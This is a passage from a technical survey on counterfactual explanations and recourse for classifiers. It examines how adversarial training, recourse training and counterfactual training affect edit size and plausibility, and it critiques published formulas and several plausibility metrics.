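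Whatever search is used, the shallow model does need a larger edit, with a shortest valid edit of 1 compared with 0.25 for the steep model. Its small weights are only part of the reason. Dividing a model's weights and bias by four also divides the applicant's score by four, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. In the example, both models give the applicant the same score, which puts the boundary four times as far away in the shallow one. Shrinking the weights and bias together lengthens the edit only if the search is set to reach a fixed level of confidence. For a logistic model, 95% probability corresponds to a score of 2.94, and reaching it from the boundary takes an edit of length 1.5 in the steep model and 5.9 in the shallow one.

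The gradient search finds larger changes for robust classifiers, but part of the increase could come from its target score and penalty. Growing Spheres has neither and searches for the nearest point with a different label, so the larger changes it finds are better evidence that the decision boundary itself moved away from the people being classified.

Krishna and colleagues print a different formula for the edit, in the published paper as well as the preprint:

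$$\zeta=\frac{m\,\lambda}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

The extra $\lambda$ in the numerator can't be right, because it makes the edit vanish as the distance penalty goes to zero, even though the search can then reach the target. The two formulas agree at $\lambda=1$, but at $\lambda=0.1$ the printed one gives the shallow model an edit of length 0.14 instead of 1.43.

The error seems to go back to Pawelczyk and colleagues. Their lemma gives the correct edit, but in the remark after it they recommend setting $\lambda$ to $\|w\|_2^2/(\|w\|_2^2-1)$, which follows only from the version with the extra factor. This value is negative when the model's weight norm is below 1. They also describe a search that raises $\lambda$ until the score reaches its target. That suits the 2017 formula, but here $\lambda$ multiplies the distance, so the search has to lower it.

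The error affects the first theorem on the size of the change. In the example, the weights differ by at least 1.5, and the theorem's limit with $\Delta=1.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$ is 0.55. The correct edits differ in length by 0.94, which contradicts the two-sided version in the proof. Without the extra factor, the limit would be 5.5, which holds but is not very informative. The proof for wide networks uses the correct formula, and the experiments don't depend on either result.

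### Models that may reject everyone

Validity could also be zero because the model predicts the unfavourable class for every possible input. In that case no counterfactual exists, so taking more steps would not help.

Adversarial training can produce such a model. For logistic regression under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the training loss is lowest with all weights at zero exactly when

$$\tfrac12\,|\mu_i^{+}-\mu_i^{-}|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every feature } i,$$

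where $\mu_i^{+}$ and $\mu_i^{-}$ are the feature's averages in the two classes. The left side has to exceed $\epsilon$ for a feature to be worth using, the same threshold as in the earlier linear classifier. If no feature passes it, only the bias survives, and the model puts everyone in the larger class.

At a radius of 0.25, this collapse happens unless the class averages of some feature differ by more than 0.5. A yes-or-no feature coded as 0 and 1 would have to be more than 50 percentage points more common in one class than in the other. Few single features of a person predict income or credit risk that well, so a collapse somewhere above 0.2 is quite plausible for logistic regression on data coded this way. Neural networks can combine features, so they may collapse only at a larger radius.

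The published results can't settle whether the models came to give everyone the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues plot accuracy under attack, which rises with the training radius, but not ordinary accuracy or the share of people who receive the favourable prediction. A model that always predicts the larger class would look good on such a plot, because attacks can't change its predictions and its accuracy equals that class's share of the data. On Adult, where most people are in the unfavourable class, it would reject everybody. A map of neighbouring Adult test points is weak evidence against a sudden collapse in the networks, since the number of valid recourses declined gradually between radii of 0 and 0.25, but it covers only one neighbourhood. Reporting how many people each model accepts would show whether the drop to zero reflects harder recourse or a model that has stopped distinguishing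 between people.

### When a higher cost is a harm

If the distance to the decision boundary grows, applicants have to do more to get a loan. Whether that is bad for them depends on which changes no longer work with the robust model. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. If the model stops responding to pets, she has to do more to get the loan, but the advice to claim more pets had nothing to do with her ability to repay.

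Altmeyer and colleagues think that counterfactuals can require larger changes and be valid less often because training has removed solutions that needed only small changes but were implausible or adversarial. They add that validity alone is of little use to a person, since valid recourse may require far too large a change to carry out. This makes a robust model's lower validity less of a concern, but it also means that a longer search, which restores validity by finding very distant counterfactuals, does not restore useful recourse.

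The opposite is just as possible. A somewhat higher income or a smaller debt can really turn a bad credit risk into a good one. A model trained to ignore every change within its radius will ignore this one too if it falls within that radius. Tramèr and colleagues found the same excessive invariance in digit classifiers, but here it affects people who have really improved their finances.

Telling whether a lost recourse was a trick or an improvement requires knowing what happens to people after they change. Ross and colleagues point out that someone may raise their income as advised, receive the loan and still fail to repay it. Nobody knows the true label of a person who has not yet made the change. The experiments of Krishna and colleagues measure only the size of the change and the model's prediction, so they can't show which of the two the lost recourses were.

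Distance is also a poor measure of effort. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* stresses that the effort recourse takes depends heavily on the domain and the use. An $\ell_2$ norm adds a change in working hours to a change in savings as if they were the same kind of thing, and it assigns a finite distance to becoming younger, which is impossible. It can even reverse which classifier appears to need the larger change. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, the robust classifier's edit was a third as long as the other in the $\ell_2$ norm because it changed only one feature. The increase that Krishna and colleagues measured therefore applies to their datasets and models, and adversarial training need not increase the $\ell_2$ distance in every case.

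### Training a model to offer recourse

If training can take recourse away, it can also supply it. Ross and colleagues turn the adversarial objective around:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Bigl[\ell\bigl(g_\theta(x),y\bigr)+\lambda\min_{\delta\in D}\ell\bigl(g_\theta(x+\delta),1\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the model's score $g_\theta(x)$. In the second, $D$ is the set of changes a person could reasonably make, and 1 is the favourable class. The method looks for the change in $D$ that brings the score closest to the favourable class, and trains the model to assign that class after the change, rather than training it to resist the most damaging change.

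The designer chooses $D$ for each application. For example, $D$ can exclude age, or allow working hours to rise but not fall. To keep training fast, the method approximates the loss as linear around each person, which turns the inner search into a linear program that computers can solve quickly.

A second stage adds a guarantee by applying the recommended change to people who were not in the training data, then setting the model's acceptance threshold low enough that nearly all of them pass after the change. With the settings in the paper, there is a 95% chance that the resulting model offers recourse to at least 95% of people, as long as future applicants come from the same population. People whom the model accepts immediately count as having recourse, so a model that accepts everyone would satisfy the guarantee.

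The table compares networks given ordinary training with networks given recourse training, before the second stage. The last two columns give the share of rejected people for whom gradient descent found recourse.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, recourse | Recourse found, ordinary | Recourse found, recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.0% | 78.7% | 21.0% | 49.6% |
| Compas | 66.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 100% |
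| Bail | 64.3% | 62.9% | 31.7% | 100% |
| German Credit | 60.0% | 52.7% | 80.4% | 86.4% |

Accuracy on Compas fell by ten percentage points, which is a noticeable loss, although Ross and colleagues say the gains came without one. The other published figures for that dataset imply that the ordinary network accepted about 72% of people and the new one about 98%. Accepting everybody would have been about 55% accurate, hardly worse than the new network's 56.5%. The test set had 500 people, so the perfect recourse rate is based on only about ten rejected people in each of three runs. The results on Adult are more convincing. The share accepted barely changed, from about 32% to 34%, while recourse among those rejected more than doubled and accuracy fell by about four points.

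Results for the guarantee were similar. On Compas, Bail and German Credit, lowering the threshold of an ordinary network met the guarantee about as well as recourse training did. The training helped on Adult, where meeting the guarantee reduced the ordinary network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.70 to 0.40, and the recourse-trained network's from 0.64 to 0.53.

Two further tests assessed whether the new recourses are realistic. In the first, classifiers trained to tell them from real records did little better than chance, with accuracies between 47% and 56%. This test is fairly easy to pass, because each recourse changes at most two features of a real person's record, by less than a standard deviation. The second test used German Credit, the only dataset with a published causal model. Recourses consistent with that model became more common as the weight on the new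 term increased. Neither test shows that people who followed the advice would repay their loans.

Ross and colleagues found little sign that the method makes a model easier to attack, even though it rewards the most effective small changes. When they added random noise to the features that people can change, 92.6% of decisions on Adult stayed the same, compared with 97.6% for the ordinary network, and on Compas all of them did. But random noise is much weaker than an attack that chooses the worst direction, and a network that accepts nearly everyone has few decisions that noise could flip.

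Recourse training and adversarial training directly conflict only when they cover the same changes. A lender could train a model to resist changes to features that applicants can't alter or that have no bearing on repayment, while keeping it responsive to income and debt. Ross and colleagues did not test this combination. Applicants could still cheat by forging a payslip, because the model would respond to a false income as it would to a real one, so the lender would have to check the documents.

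## How plausibility is scored, and how robust models score

A counterfactual can reverse a lender's decision with a small change to the application and still describe an applicant who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of employment. Researchers use plausibility scores to catch such cases. They also use them to measure whether adversarial training makes counterfactuals look more like real members of the target class, as it seemed to in the pictures. The result depends heavily on the choice of score, and under several common scores adversarial noise can rank above a readable edit.

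### What the data contain and what the classifier has learned

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, define plausibility through the true distribution of examples in the target class, $p(x\mid y^+)$. A counterfactual $x'$ is plausible if it could have been drawn from that distribution:

$$x'\sim p(x\mid y^+).$$

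For the class "cat", this is the distribution of real cat photographs. Their definition of faithfulness replaces it with the distribution that the classifier has learned:

$$x'\sim p_\theta(x\mid y^+),\qquad p_\theta(x\mid y^+)\propto\exp\bigl(M_\theta(x)[y^+]\bigr).$$

Here $M_\theta(x)[y^+]$ is the classifier's raw output for the target class, before conversion to a probability. This is the same energy-based reading of a classifier as in JEM, with the energy $E_\theta(x\mid y^+)=-M_\theta(x)[y^+]$. One can draw samples from the learned distribution as JEM does, starting from a random input and taking steps with a little noise $r_j$:

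$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\tfrac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon_j r_j.$$

Many runs give a sample of what the classifier regards as typical cats.

Validity is a much weaker condition than faithfulness. Altmeyer and colleagues made three counterfactuals from one handwritten 9, and a simple network classified each as a 7 with very high confidence. One looked almost identical to the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and one looked like a real 7. All three were valid, so validity can't show which best represents what the network has learned about sevens.

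To teach a viewer about a class such as "cat", a counterfactual must be both faithful and plausible. If it is plausible but unfaithful, its realism may come from the search method, and it could look just as good for a classifier that has learned nothing about cats. A faithful but implausible counterfactual represents the classifier correctly but teaches the viewer nothing about cats. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues therefore judge a model by how far its faithful, valid counterfactuals are also plausible and respect limits on what people can change.

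A weakness of the definition of faithfulness is that, for a plain network, the score partly measures something that has no effect on the network's decisions. Ordinary training does not determine the energy, so two classifiers can give every input the same class probabilities and still have different faithful counterfactuals.

### Searching for faithful counterfactuals

The same paper introduces ECCCo, a search that aims for faithfulness first and leaves plausibility to the classifier. It minimises

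$$\ell\bigl(M_\theta(x'),y^+\bigr)+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The first two terms are the usual loss and distance penalty. The third pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that are typical of the target class as the classifier models it. The last is based on conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to turn a classifier's output into a set of labels that could reasonably apply. The penalty $\Omega$ grows with the size of this set, so it discourages ambiguous counterfactuals.

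The table shows results on California Housing, a dataset of house prices, for an ensemble of plain networks and an ensemble of JEMs. REVISE searches for counterfactuals through a separate generative model. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from a counterfactual to samples from the classifier's own distribution, and implausibility is the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the target class.

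| Classifier | Search | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | Distance penalty only | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Plain ensemble | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Plain ensemble | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| JEM ensemble | Distance penalty only | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| JEM ensemble | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| JEM ensemble | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the plain ensemble, the most faithful counterfactuals were also the least plausible. REVISE gave almost the same implausibility for both ensembles, so one could not tell from its counterfactuals alone which ensemble had learned the data better. With ECCCo, the difference was obvious. Comparing training methods by the plausibility of their counterfactuals therefore requires a search that adds as little realism of its own as possible. Altmeyer and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks.

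### Distance to real examples

The implausibility score in the table is the mean distance from the counterfactual to a sample $X^+$ of real examples from the target class:

$$\mathrm{impl}(x')=\frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x\in X^+}d(x',x).$$

An earlier version used only the nearest real example. Altmeyer and colleagues switched to the mean because the nearest example might be an outlier.

The mean creates a different problem, because it favours points in the middle of a class even if no real example lies there. Suppose the target class forms a circle of radius 1. The centre is 1 away from every member, while each member is on average 1.27 away from the others, so the empty centre scores better than any real example. If the other class forms a smaller circle inside this one, as in one common test dataset, a counterfactual that has barely moved from its starting point can score better than one that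 lies exactly on the target circle. For images, the mean similarly favours a blurry average over a sharp picture. The score also depends on which distance measure is used, and this varies between studies.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the problem by comparing the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real examples. It uses a kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart:

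$$k(a,b)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|a-b\|_2^2}{2s^2}\Bigr).$$

With bars for averages over pairs of different points, the squared discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x'_i,x'_j)}+\overline{k(x_i,x_j)}-2\,\overline{k(x'_i,x_j)}.$$

If the counterfactuals have the same distribution as the real examples, the three averages cancel out, apart from sampling error. If the counterfactuals were crowded at the centre of the circle, they would be much more similar to each other than to the real examples, and the score would rise. The score's usefulness depends on the length scale $s$. At $s=0.5$, two points 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.61, and points 2 apart have 0.0003. If typical distances in the data are much larger than $s$, nearly all the similarities are close to zero and the score carries little information.

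### Scores that use other networks

The IM1 and IM2 scores use autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on cats should reconstruct a cat well and a dog badly. Let $A_t$ be an autoencoder trained on the target class, $A_o$ one trained on the original class, and $A$ one trained on all classes. Then

$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\|x'-A_t(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'-A_o(x')\|_2^2+\varepsilon},\qquad \mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\|A_t(x')-A(x')\|_2^2}{\|x'\|_1+\varepsilon},$$

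where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both. IM1 is below 1 if the target class's autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual better than the original class's does. IM2 is low if the target class's autoencoder and the general one agree on the reconstruction.

Some classes are easier to reconstruct than others, which distorts IM1. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, turned a handwritten 1 into a 7 and into a 0 that looked about equally realistic, but the 7 scored twice as well. IM2 has more serious problems. In another example from that paper, an almost black image scored better than a readable 8, presumably because it contained so little to reconstruct. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and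 Aleatoric Uncertainties*, dropped IM2 after finding that it did not significantly distinguish real data from junk.

The FID scores reported earlier for image edits come from the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of a network's internal features for real images and counterfactuals:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

A metric that compares two sets of images ignores which counterfactual belongs to which original, so a method could get an excellent score even if it returned an unrelated photograph of a cat for every request.

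Oracle agreement asks a second classifier $o$ for its opinion. For a set $C$ of counterfactuals made for classifier $f$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf 1\bigl[f(c)=o(c)\bigr].$$

If all the counterfactuals in $C$ are valid, this score is the share of them that the oracle also assigns to the target class. Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed it on the assumption that adversarial noise is specific to one model, while a real change of class should also change other models' predictions. For images with several labels, they suggest using a separate oracle for each label and measuring how much its prediction changes. For example, adding makeup to a face should affect the predictions for "makeup" and perhaps "lipstick", but not "smiling".

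### Which scores noise can fool

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the scores on three search methods, using MNIST digits and CelebA-HQ faces with or without makeup. The first method is a gradient search similar to that of Wachter and colleagues, and the second also steers the search towards a typical example, or prototype, of the target class. Judged by eye, both produced small, unrealistic changes. The third method uses a classifier that can run backwards to generate images, and its changes were larger and much easier to recognise. A good score should therefore rank the third method first.

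| Score | Gradient | Prototype | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM1, digits (lower is better) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| IM1, faces | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| IM2 × 100, digits (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| IM2 × 100, faces | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| FID, digits (lower is better) | 50 | 308 | 91 |
| FID, faces | 206 | 484 | 98 |
| Oracle agreement, digits (higher is better) | 73% | 38% | 93% |
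| Oracle agreement, faces | 83% | 33% | 90% |

IM1 and IM2 ranked the generative method first on digits but last on faces, where their scores for the three methods were nearly the same. FID scored the gradient search's edits better than the generative method's on digits, but ranked the generative method first on faces. Only oracle agreement ranked the generative method first on both. This is encouraging, but it covers only three methods and two datasets, and the researchers judged the metrics against their own impression of the pictures.

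Even scores that rank methods correctly are hard to compare between papers, because they can change with the scale of the pixel values. Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the digits' pixel values from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1] and retrained the scoring networks. For the same counterfactuals, the generative method's IM2 score rose from 0.17 to 1.47, which is worse than the other two methods' scores on the original scale. Oracle agreement for the gradient search fell from 73% to 48%.

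The network used to score plausibility may also share the weaknesses of the model being explained. Hvilshøj and colleagues computed FID from the features of a network identical to the one that the gradient and prototype methods were explaining. Noise that makes this network classify an image as a 7 also tends to push the image's internal features towards those of real sevens, and FID is computed from those features. This may be why the noisy edits scored so well on digits, although it doesn't explain the prototype method's poor result.

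An independently trained oracle is better but can still be fooled, as Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge. Crawford and colleagues found that at the usual attack radius, nearly all the noise that fools one standard network also affects others of the same design. A standard oracle may therefore give a good score to an edit that no person can see, and the 83% agreement on faces for edits that looked adversarial suggests that this happens often. A robust oracle would be unaffected by most of the noise, but it might also miss small, real changes of class, and it would probably give higher scores to edits made with robust classifiers. Human judges avoid both problems but are too slow and expensive for routine use.

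### Scores that disagree

Two of these scores, the mean-distance score and IM1, were almost unrelated in a 2026 comparison, which suggests that they measure different properties. *Does Target Class Matter?*, by Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, used five search methods and nine network designs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, aiming at every possible target class. It computed the mean-distance score with structural similarity, an image comparison for which higher is better, so agreement with IM1 should appear as a negative correlation. The correlation was 0.01 across 22,877 MNIST counterfactuals and −0.07 across 12,353 CIFAR-10 counterfactuals.

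The choice of score can determine whether a method ranks as the most or the least plausible. On MNIST, a prototype-guided search had the best average IM1 score (1.08, against 1.60 to 3.46 for the other methods) but the worst similarity to real examples (0.14, against 0.50 to 0.57).

Kareem and colleagues propose another score, Moran's $I$, which comes from geography and needs no network. It measures how much neighbouring pixels resemble each other:

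$$I=\frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $w_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbouring pixels and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of these weights. A smooth image scores close to 1, random noise about 0, and a checkerboard −1. In one example, an original 7 scored 0.72, and a counterfactual with a checkerboard pattern in one corner scored 0.45. The score catches visible noise of this kind, but it says nothing about the class, and faint noise barely changes it. An untouched photograph of a dog would be an excellent "cat". Its correlation with the similarity score was 0.26 on digits and 0.17 on CIFAR-10.

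The choice of target class also affects the average scores. One method turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of cases, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Researchers usually score only valid counterfactuals, so a method's average excludes its failures on difficult targets. The same can happen when they compare two classifiers using the same method.

### Adversarially trained ensembles and three attack strengths

Schut and colleagues used adversarial training to improve a counterfactual search that uses an ensemble of networks. At each step, the search finds the feature with the largest effect on the ensemble's loss and changes it by a fixed amount. It stops when the average probability of the target class is high enough. Averaging helps because noise that completely fools one of ten networks but doesn't affect the rest raises the average by only ten percentage points. A high average requires the networks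 to agree, which they tend to do near the training data.

In a comparison of ensembles of different sizes on MNIST, those trained adversarially had better IM1 scores than those that were not, but their edits were larger when measured by the sum of absolute changes. Adding networks also improved IM1, up to about ten networks. IM1 ranked the methods sensibly on digits in the comparison by Hvilshøj and colleagues, so the improvement is probably real, at least for this dataset. The adversarial training used single-step gradient attacks, which are weaker than PGD, but it still had an effect beyond that of averaging alone.

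Senthilkumar's (2024) TU Delft bachelor's thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, gives a more direct comparison. Senthilkumar trained small networks on MNIST and California Housing, either normally or with PGD at $\ell_\infty$ radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, then generated counterfactuals using ECCCo without its conformal term. One version stopped the search at the decision boundary, as soon as the target class reached 50% probability. The other continued until the loss gradient was almost zero or the search had taken 1,000 steps, which should show what the network has learned is typical of the class.

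The table gives the average distance to the 100 nearest real examples of the target class, measured by structural dissimilarity for digits and ordinary distance for housing. Lower values indicate greater plausibility.

| Training | Digits, at boundary | Digits, beyond it | Housing, at boundary | Housing, beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.437 | 0.390 | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Radius 0.05 | 0.416 | 0.262 | 1.39 | 2.63 |
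| Radius 0.1 | 0.411 | 0.236 | 1.22 | 2.88 |
| Radius 0.3 | 0.412 | 0.221 | 1.20 | 2.76 |

On digits, adversarial training reduced implausibility by only about 5% at the decision boundary, but beyond it the strongest training reduced implausibility by 43%. Training with the weakest attack achieved most of that 43% reduction, even though it raised accuracy under a fairly strong PGD attack only from 0.2% to 6.2%. So counterfactuals can become much more plausible before a network becomes robust in any practical sense.

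On housing data, the robust networks scored better at the boundary and worse beyond it. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the inputs the network scores as most typical away from the real data. Ordinary accuracy also fell more on housing data, from 85.7% to 77.1% at the largest radius, than on digits, where it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%, so adversarial training seems to suit the housing data less well.

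The stopping rule may also contribute. For the previous section's two linear models, the gradient of the logistic loss falls below 0.01 at a distance of 2.6 past the boundary when the weight norm is 2, and at 7.8 when it is 0.5. If adversarial training similarly made the housing networks' slopes shallower, the search would have carried their counterfactuals further past the real examples before stopping. Even for the standard network, the counterfactuals beyond the boundary were less plausible than those at it, so the search was probably overshooting. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots when its energy term is poorly controlled.

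### Training on counterfactuals

Adversarial training improves plausibility as a side effect, whereas counterfactual training makes it part of the training objective. It searches for counterfactuals during training and trains the network to treat them as not yet plausible enough. For a loan classifier, one round works as follows.

1. The procedure picks a rejected applicant from the training data, a target class ("approved") and a real approved applicant $x^+$.
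2. It searches for a counterfactual on the current network, with at most 30 steps by default.
3. It keeps an early version of the counterfactual, $x'_{\text{AE}}$, in which no feature has yet moved by as much as $\varepsilon$. If the search reaches the required probability, it also keeps the finished version, $x'_{\text{CE}}$.
4. It updates the weights so that the network finds the real approved applicant more typical of "approved" and the finished counterfactual less typical, while still labelling the early version "rejected".

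Altmeyer and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\ell\bigl(M_\theta(x),y\bigr)+\lambda_{\text{div}}\bigl[E_\theta(x^+,y^+)-E_\theta(x'_{\text{CE}},y^+)\bigr]+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\ell\bigl(M_\theta(x'_{\text{AE}}),y_{\text{AE}}\bigr)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}R_\theta.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The bracket, called the contrastive divergence, lowers the energy of real examples and raises that of counterfactuals. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, the two effects cancel out. The next term is a form of adversarial training, with $y_{\text{AE}}$ as the label that the early version should keep. $R_\theta$ is the average of the squared energies and stops them from growing without limit.

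The method can also protect features that people can't change. To protect age, for example, it gives the real applicant the same age as the counterfactual before computing the bracket. The network then gets no penalty for an implausible age and has to find plausible changes in the other features.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets. Four are artificial and have two features each: two separate clusters, two overlapping clusters, two concentric circles and two interlocking moons. Four contain census, housing or credit records, and the last is MNIST. The team used small networks and generated the test counterfactuals with ECCCo, again without the conformal term. The table shows percentage changes relative to ordinary training, and negative numbers are improvements. An asterisk means the 99% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

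| Data | Mean distance | MMD | Cost, some features protected | Cost, all features free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | −26.3 | −51.3 | −16.4 | +27.1 |
| Circles | −58.9 | −93.8 | −43.0 | −40.2 |
| Moons | −19.6 | −8.0* | −5.2 | −32.5 |
| Overlapping clusters | +1.9* | +27.7* | −40.9 | −12.1 |
| Adult (census) | −0.2* | −34.4 | −4.0* | +4.6* |
| California Housing | −10.7 | −63.1 | −44.2 | +33.0 |
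| Credit card default | −10.1 | −50.4 | +18.2 | −27.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −10.7 | −24.8 | −66.0 | +22.4 |
| MNIST | −6.4 | +70.3* | +35.1 | +40.7 |
| Average | −15.6 | −25.3 | −18.5 | +1.7 |

Implausibility fell by an average of 15.6% when measured by mean distance and 25.3% when measured by MMD. A few rows strongly affect these averages. On the five real datasets, mean distance fell by an average of 7.6%. The 94% reduction in MMD on the circles data is between two values that both round to zero.

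The MNIST result on MMD is too uncertain to interpret. The standard error of the 70% increase is 218 percentage points, and both networks' scores round to 0.02. The kernel's length scale of 0.5 is probably part of the reason. The average sum of absolute differences between a counterfactual and a real digit was at least 261, over 784 pixels with values from −1 to 1. Two images that far apart have a squared $\ell_2$ distance of at least 87, and if the kernel uses the raw pixel values, their similarity is less than $10^{-75}$. Any two images would then count as unrelated unless they were nearly identical. Judging by the printed examples, though, counterfactual training made the digits more recognisable.

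Two features of the evaluation make the other results less certain too. First, the scores include only valid counterfactuals. On the credit card data, validity was 72% after counterfactual training and 100% after ordinary training, so the two averages don't cover the same people. A plausible counterfactual may have been hardest to find for the people left out. Second, counterfactual training used the same kind of search as the evaluation, so the gains might be smaller with a different search.

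### What the change does to cost

When some features were protected, cost fell on six datasets but rose by 35% on MNIST and 18% on the credit card data. Altmeyer and colleagues think that more plausible counterfactuals have to lie further from the original input, which outweighed the benefit of protecting features. This explanation is convincing for MNIST, because ordinary training leaves the network open to very small adversarial changes, and cost also rose when every pixel was free to change. It fits the credit card data less well, because when all features were free to change, counterfactuals became more plausible and their cost fell by 27%.

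The benefit of protecting age is uncertain. In theory, a network that relies less on age will respond more to features people can change, which should lower the cost of those changes. On the credit card data, the network's measured sensitivity to age fell to zero, but cost rose. On Give Me Some Credit, another credit dataset, cost fell by 66% even though sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that their sensitivity measure may be unsuitable for this second dataset. Even if so, the results on it don't support the proposed mechanism.

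### The contribution of adversarial training

These comparisons are with plain networks, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the adversarial term. To test this, Altmeyer and colleagues trained networks with either the adversarial term or the contrastive divergence removed, and they report the results in words and plots.

With only the adversarial term, mean distance improved more often than not, and the improvements on the real tabular datasets were substantial. With both terms, the contrastive divergence influenced the result more, though it also had twice the weight by default. Adding the adversarial term to it clearly improved plausibility on Adult and MNIST. On the two credit datasets, the full method was the most robust but no more plausible than the partial ones.

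The good results on tabular data seem to conflict with the thesis, in which robust housing networks produced less plausible counterfactuals beyond the boundary, but the two studies differed in both search and training. Altmeyer and colleagues stopped their search at a set probability, which makes it less likely to overshoot than a search that continues until the gradient vanishes. They also took their adversarial examples from the path towards a random target class, whereas PGD searches for the most damaging change within the radius. The ablation is therefore good evidence that training against small changes can make counterfactuals more plausible, but it doesn't measure the effect of standard adversarial training.

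None of these experiments includes text classifiers. Altmeyer and colleagues cite two text methods, Polyjuice and Counterfactual Adversarial Training, but both use counterfactuals as extra training data to make language models more robust. Neither measures whether a robust text classifier has more plausible counterfactuals. The scores would need some adaptation for text, since ECCCo and the faithfulness score move an input in small steps along a gradient, and a sentence can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

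## Explaining a standard classifier with help from a robust one

Most deployed classifiers are not adversarially trained, and replacing one with a robust network just to explain it would usually sacrifice too much accuracy. The robust network behind the best ImageNet edits of Boreiko and colleagues has an accuracy of about 58%. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) lists almost 88% for ConvNeXt-L, a standard network, but a plain search for counterfactuals on ConvNeXt-L returns noise. Several methods therefore keep the standard classifier and add a second network, a helper, to make the edits readable. The edits then show recognisable features, and the standard classifier usually changes its label. But because both networks shape each edit, the picture alone doesn't show which of them responds to a new feature, such as ears.

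### Borrowing a robust gradient

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) combines the standard classifier with a robust classifier for the same classes and a diffusion model. The diffusion model learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels, so the features of the target class have to come from a classifier. The method, DVCE, turns a dog into a "cat" as follows.

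1. It adds noise to the photograph but stops halfway to pure noise, so the rough layout survives.
2. The diffusion model estimates the clean image behind the noise. Both classifiers evaluate this estimate, which gives two gradients. The gradient $v$ is the direction that most raises the standard classifier's log-probability of "cat", and $w$ is the same for the robust classifier.
3. If $w$ is within an angle $\alpha$ of $v$, DVCE uses $w$. Otherwise it projects $w$ onto the edge of a cone of angle $\alpha$ around $v$.
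4. The diffusion model removes a little noise, and DVCE shifts the result in the direction from step 3 and also back towards the original photograph. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no noise is left.

In symbols, the projection is

$$P(w)=\begin{cases}w,&\angle(w,v)\le\alpha\\ \langle u,w\rangle\,u,&\angle(w,v)>\alpha\end{cases}\qquad u=\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|_2},$$

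where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. Augustin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 30°. As long as the two gradients are less than 120° apart, a small step in the projected direction raises the standard classifier's probability of "cat".

The first case almost never occurs. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles. When Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) generated 100 edits for *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, they found that 97.73% of the gradient pairs were more than 60° apart. If the angle is exactly 90°, the step direction is 0.87 times the standard classifier's gradient direction plus 0.5 times the robust one's.

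The standard classifier contributes the larger part of each step, but probably not of the visible change. Its gradient looks like noise, and the diffusion model removes noise. When Augustin and colleagues varied the angle from 1° to 50°, edits at 15° or less often showed no features of the target class, while all the edits at 30° or more did. The robust gradient's coefficient is only 0.26 at 15°, so the visible features appear as the robust network's share of the step grows.

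The paper's user ratings don't test how well a robust classifier helps explain a standard one. Twenty researchers in machine learning and related fields rated 44 edits, but the classifier being explained was the robust network itself, so DVCE needed no projection. They also rated edits from the $\ell_{1.5}$ search described earlier and from Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method that the team adapted.

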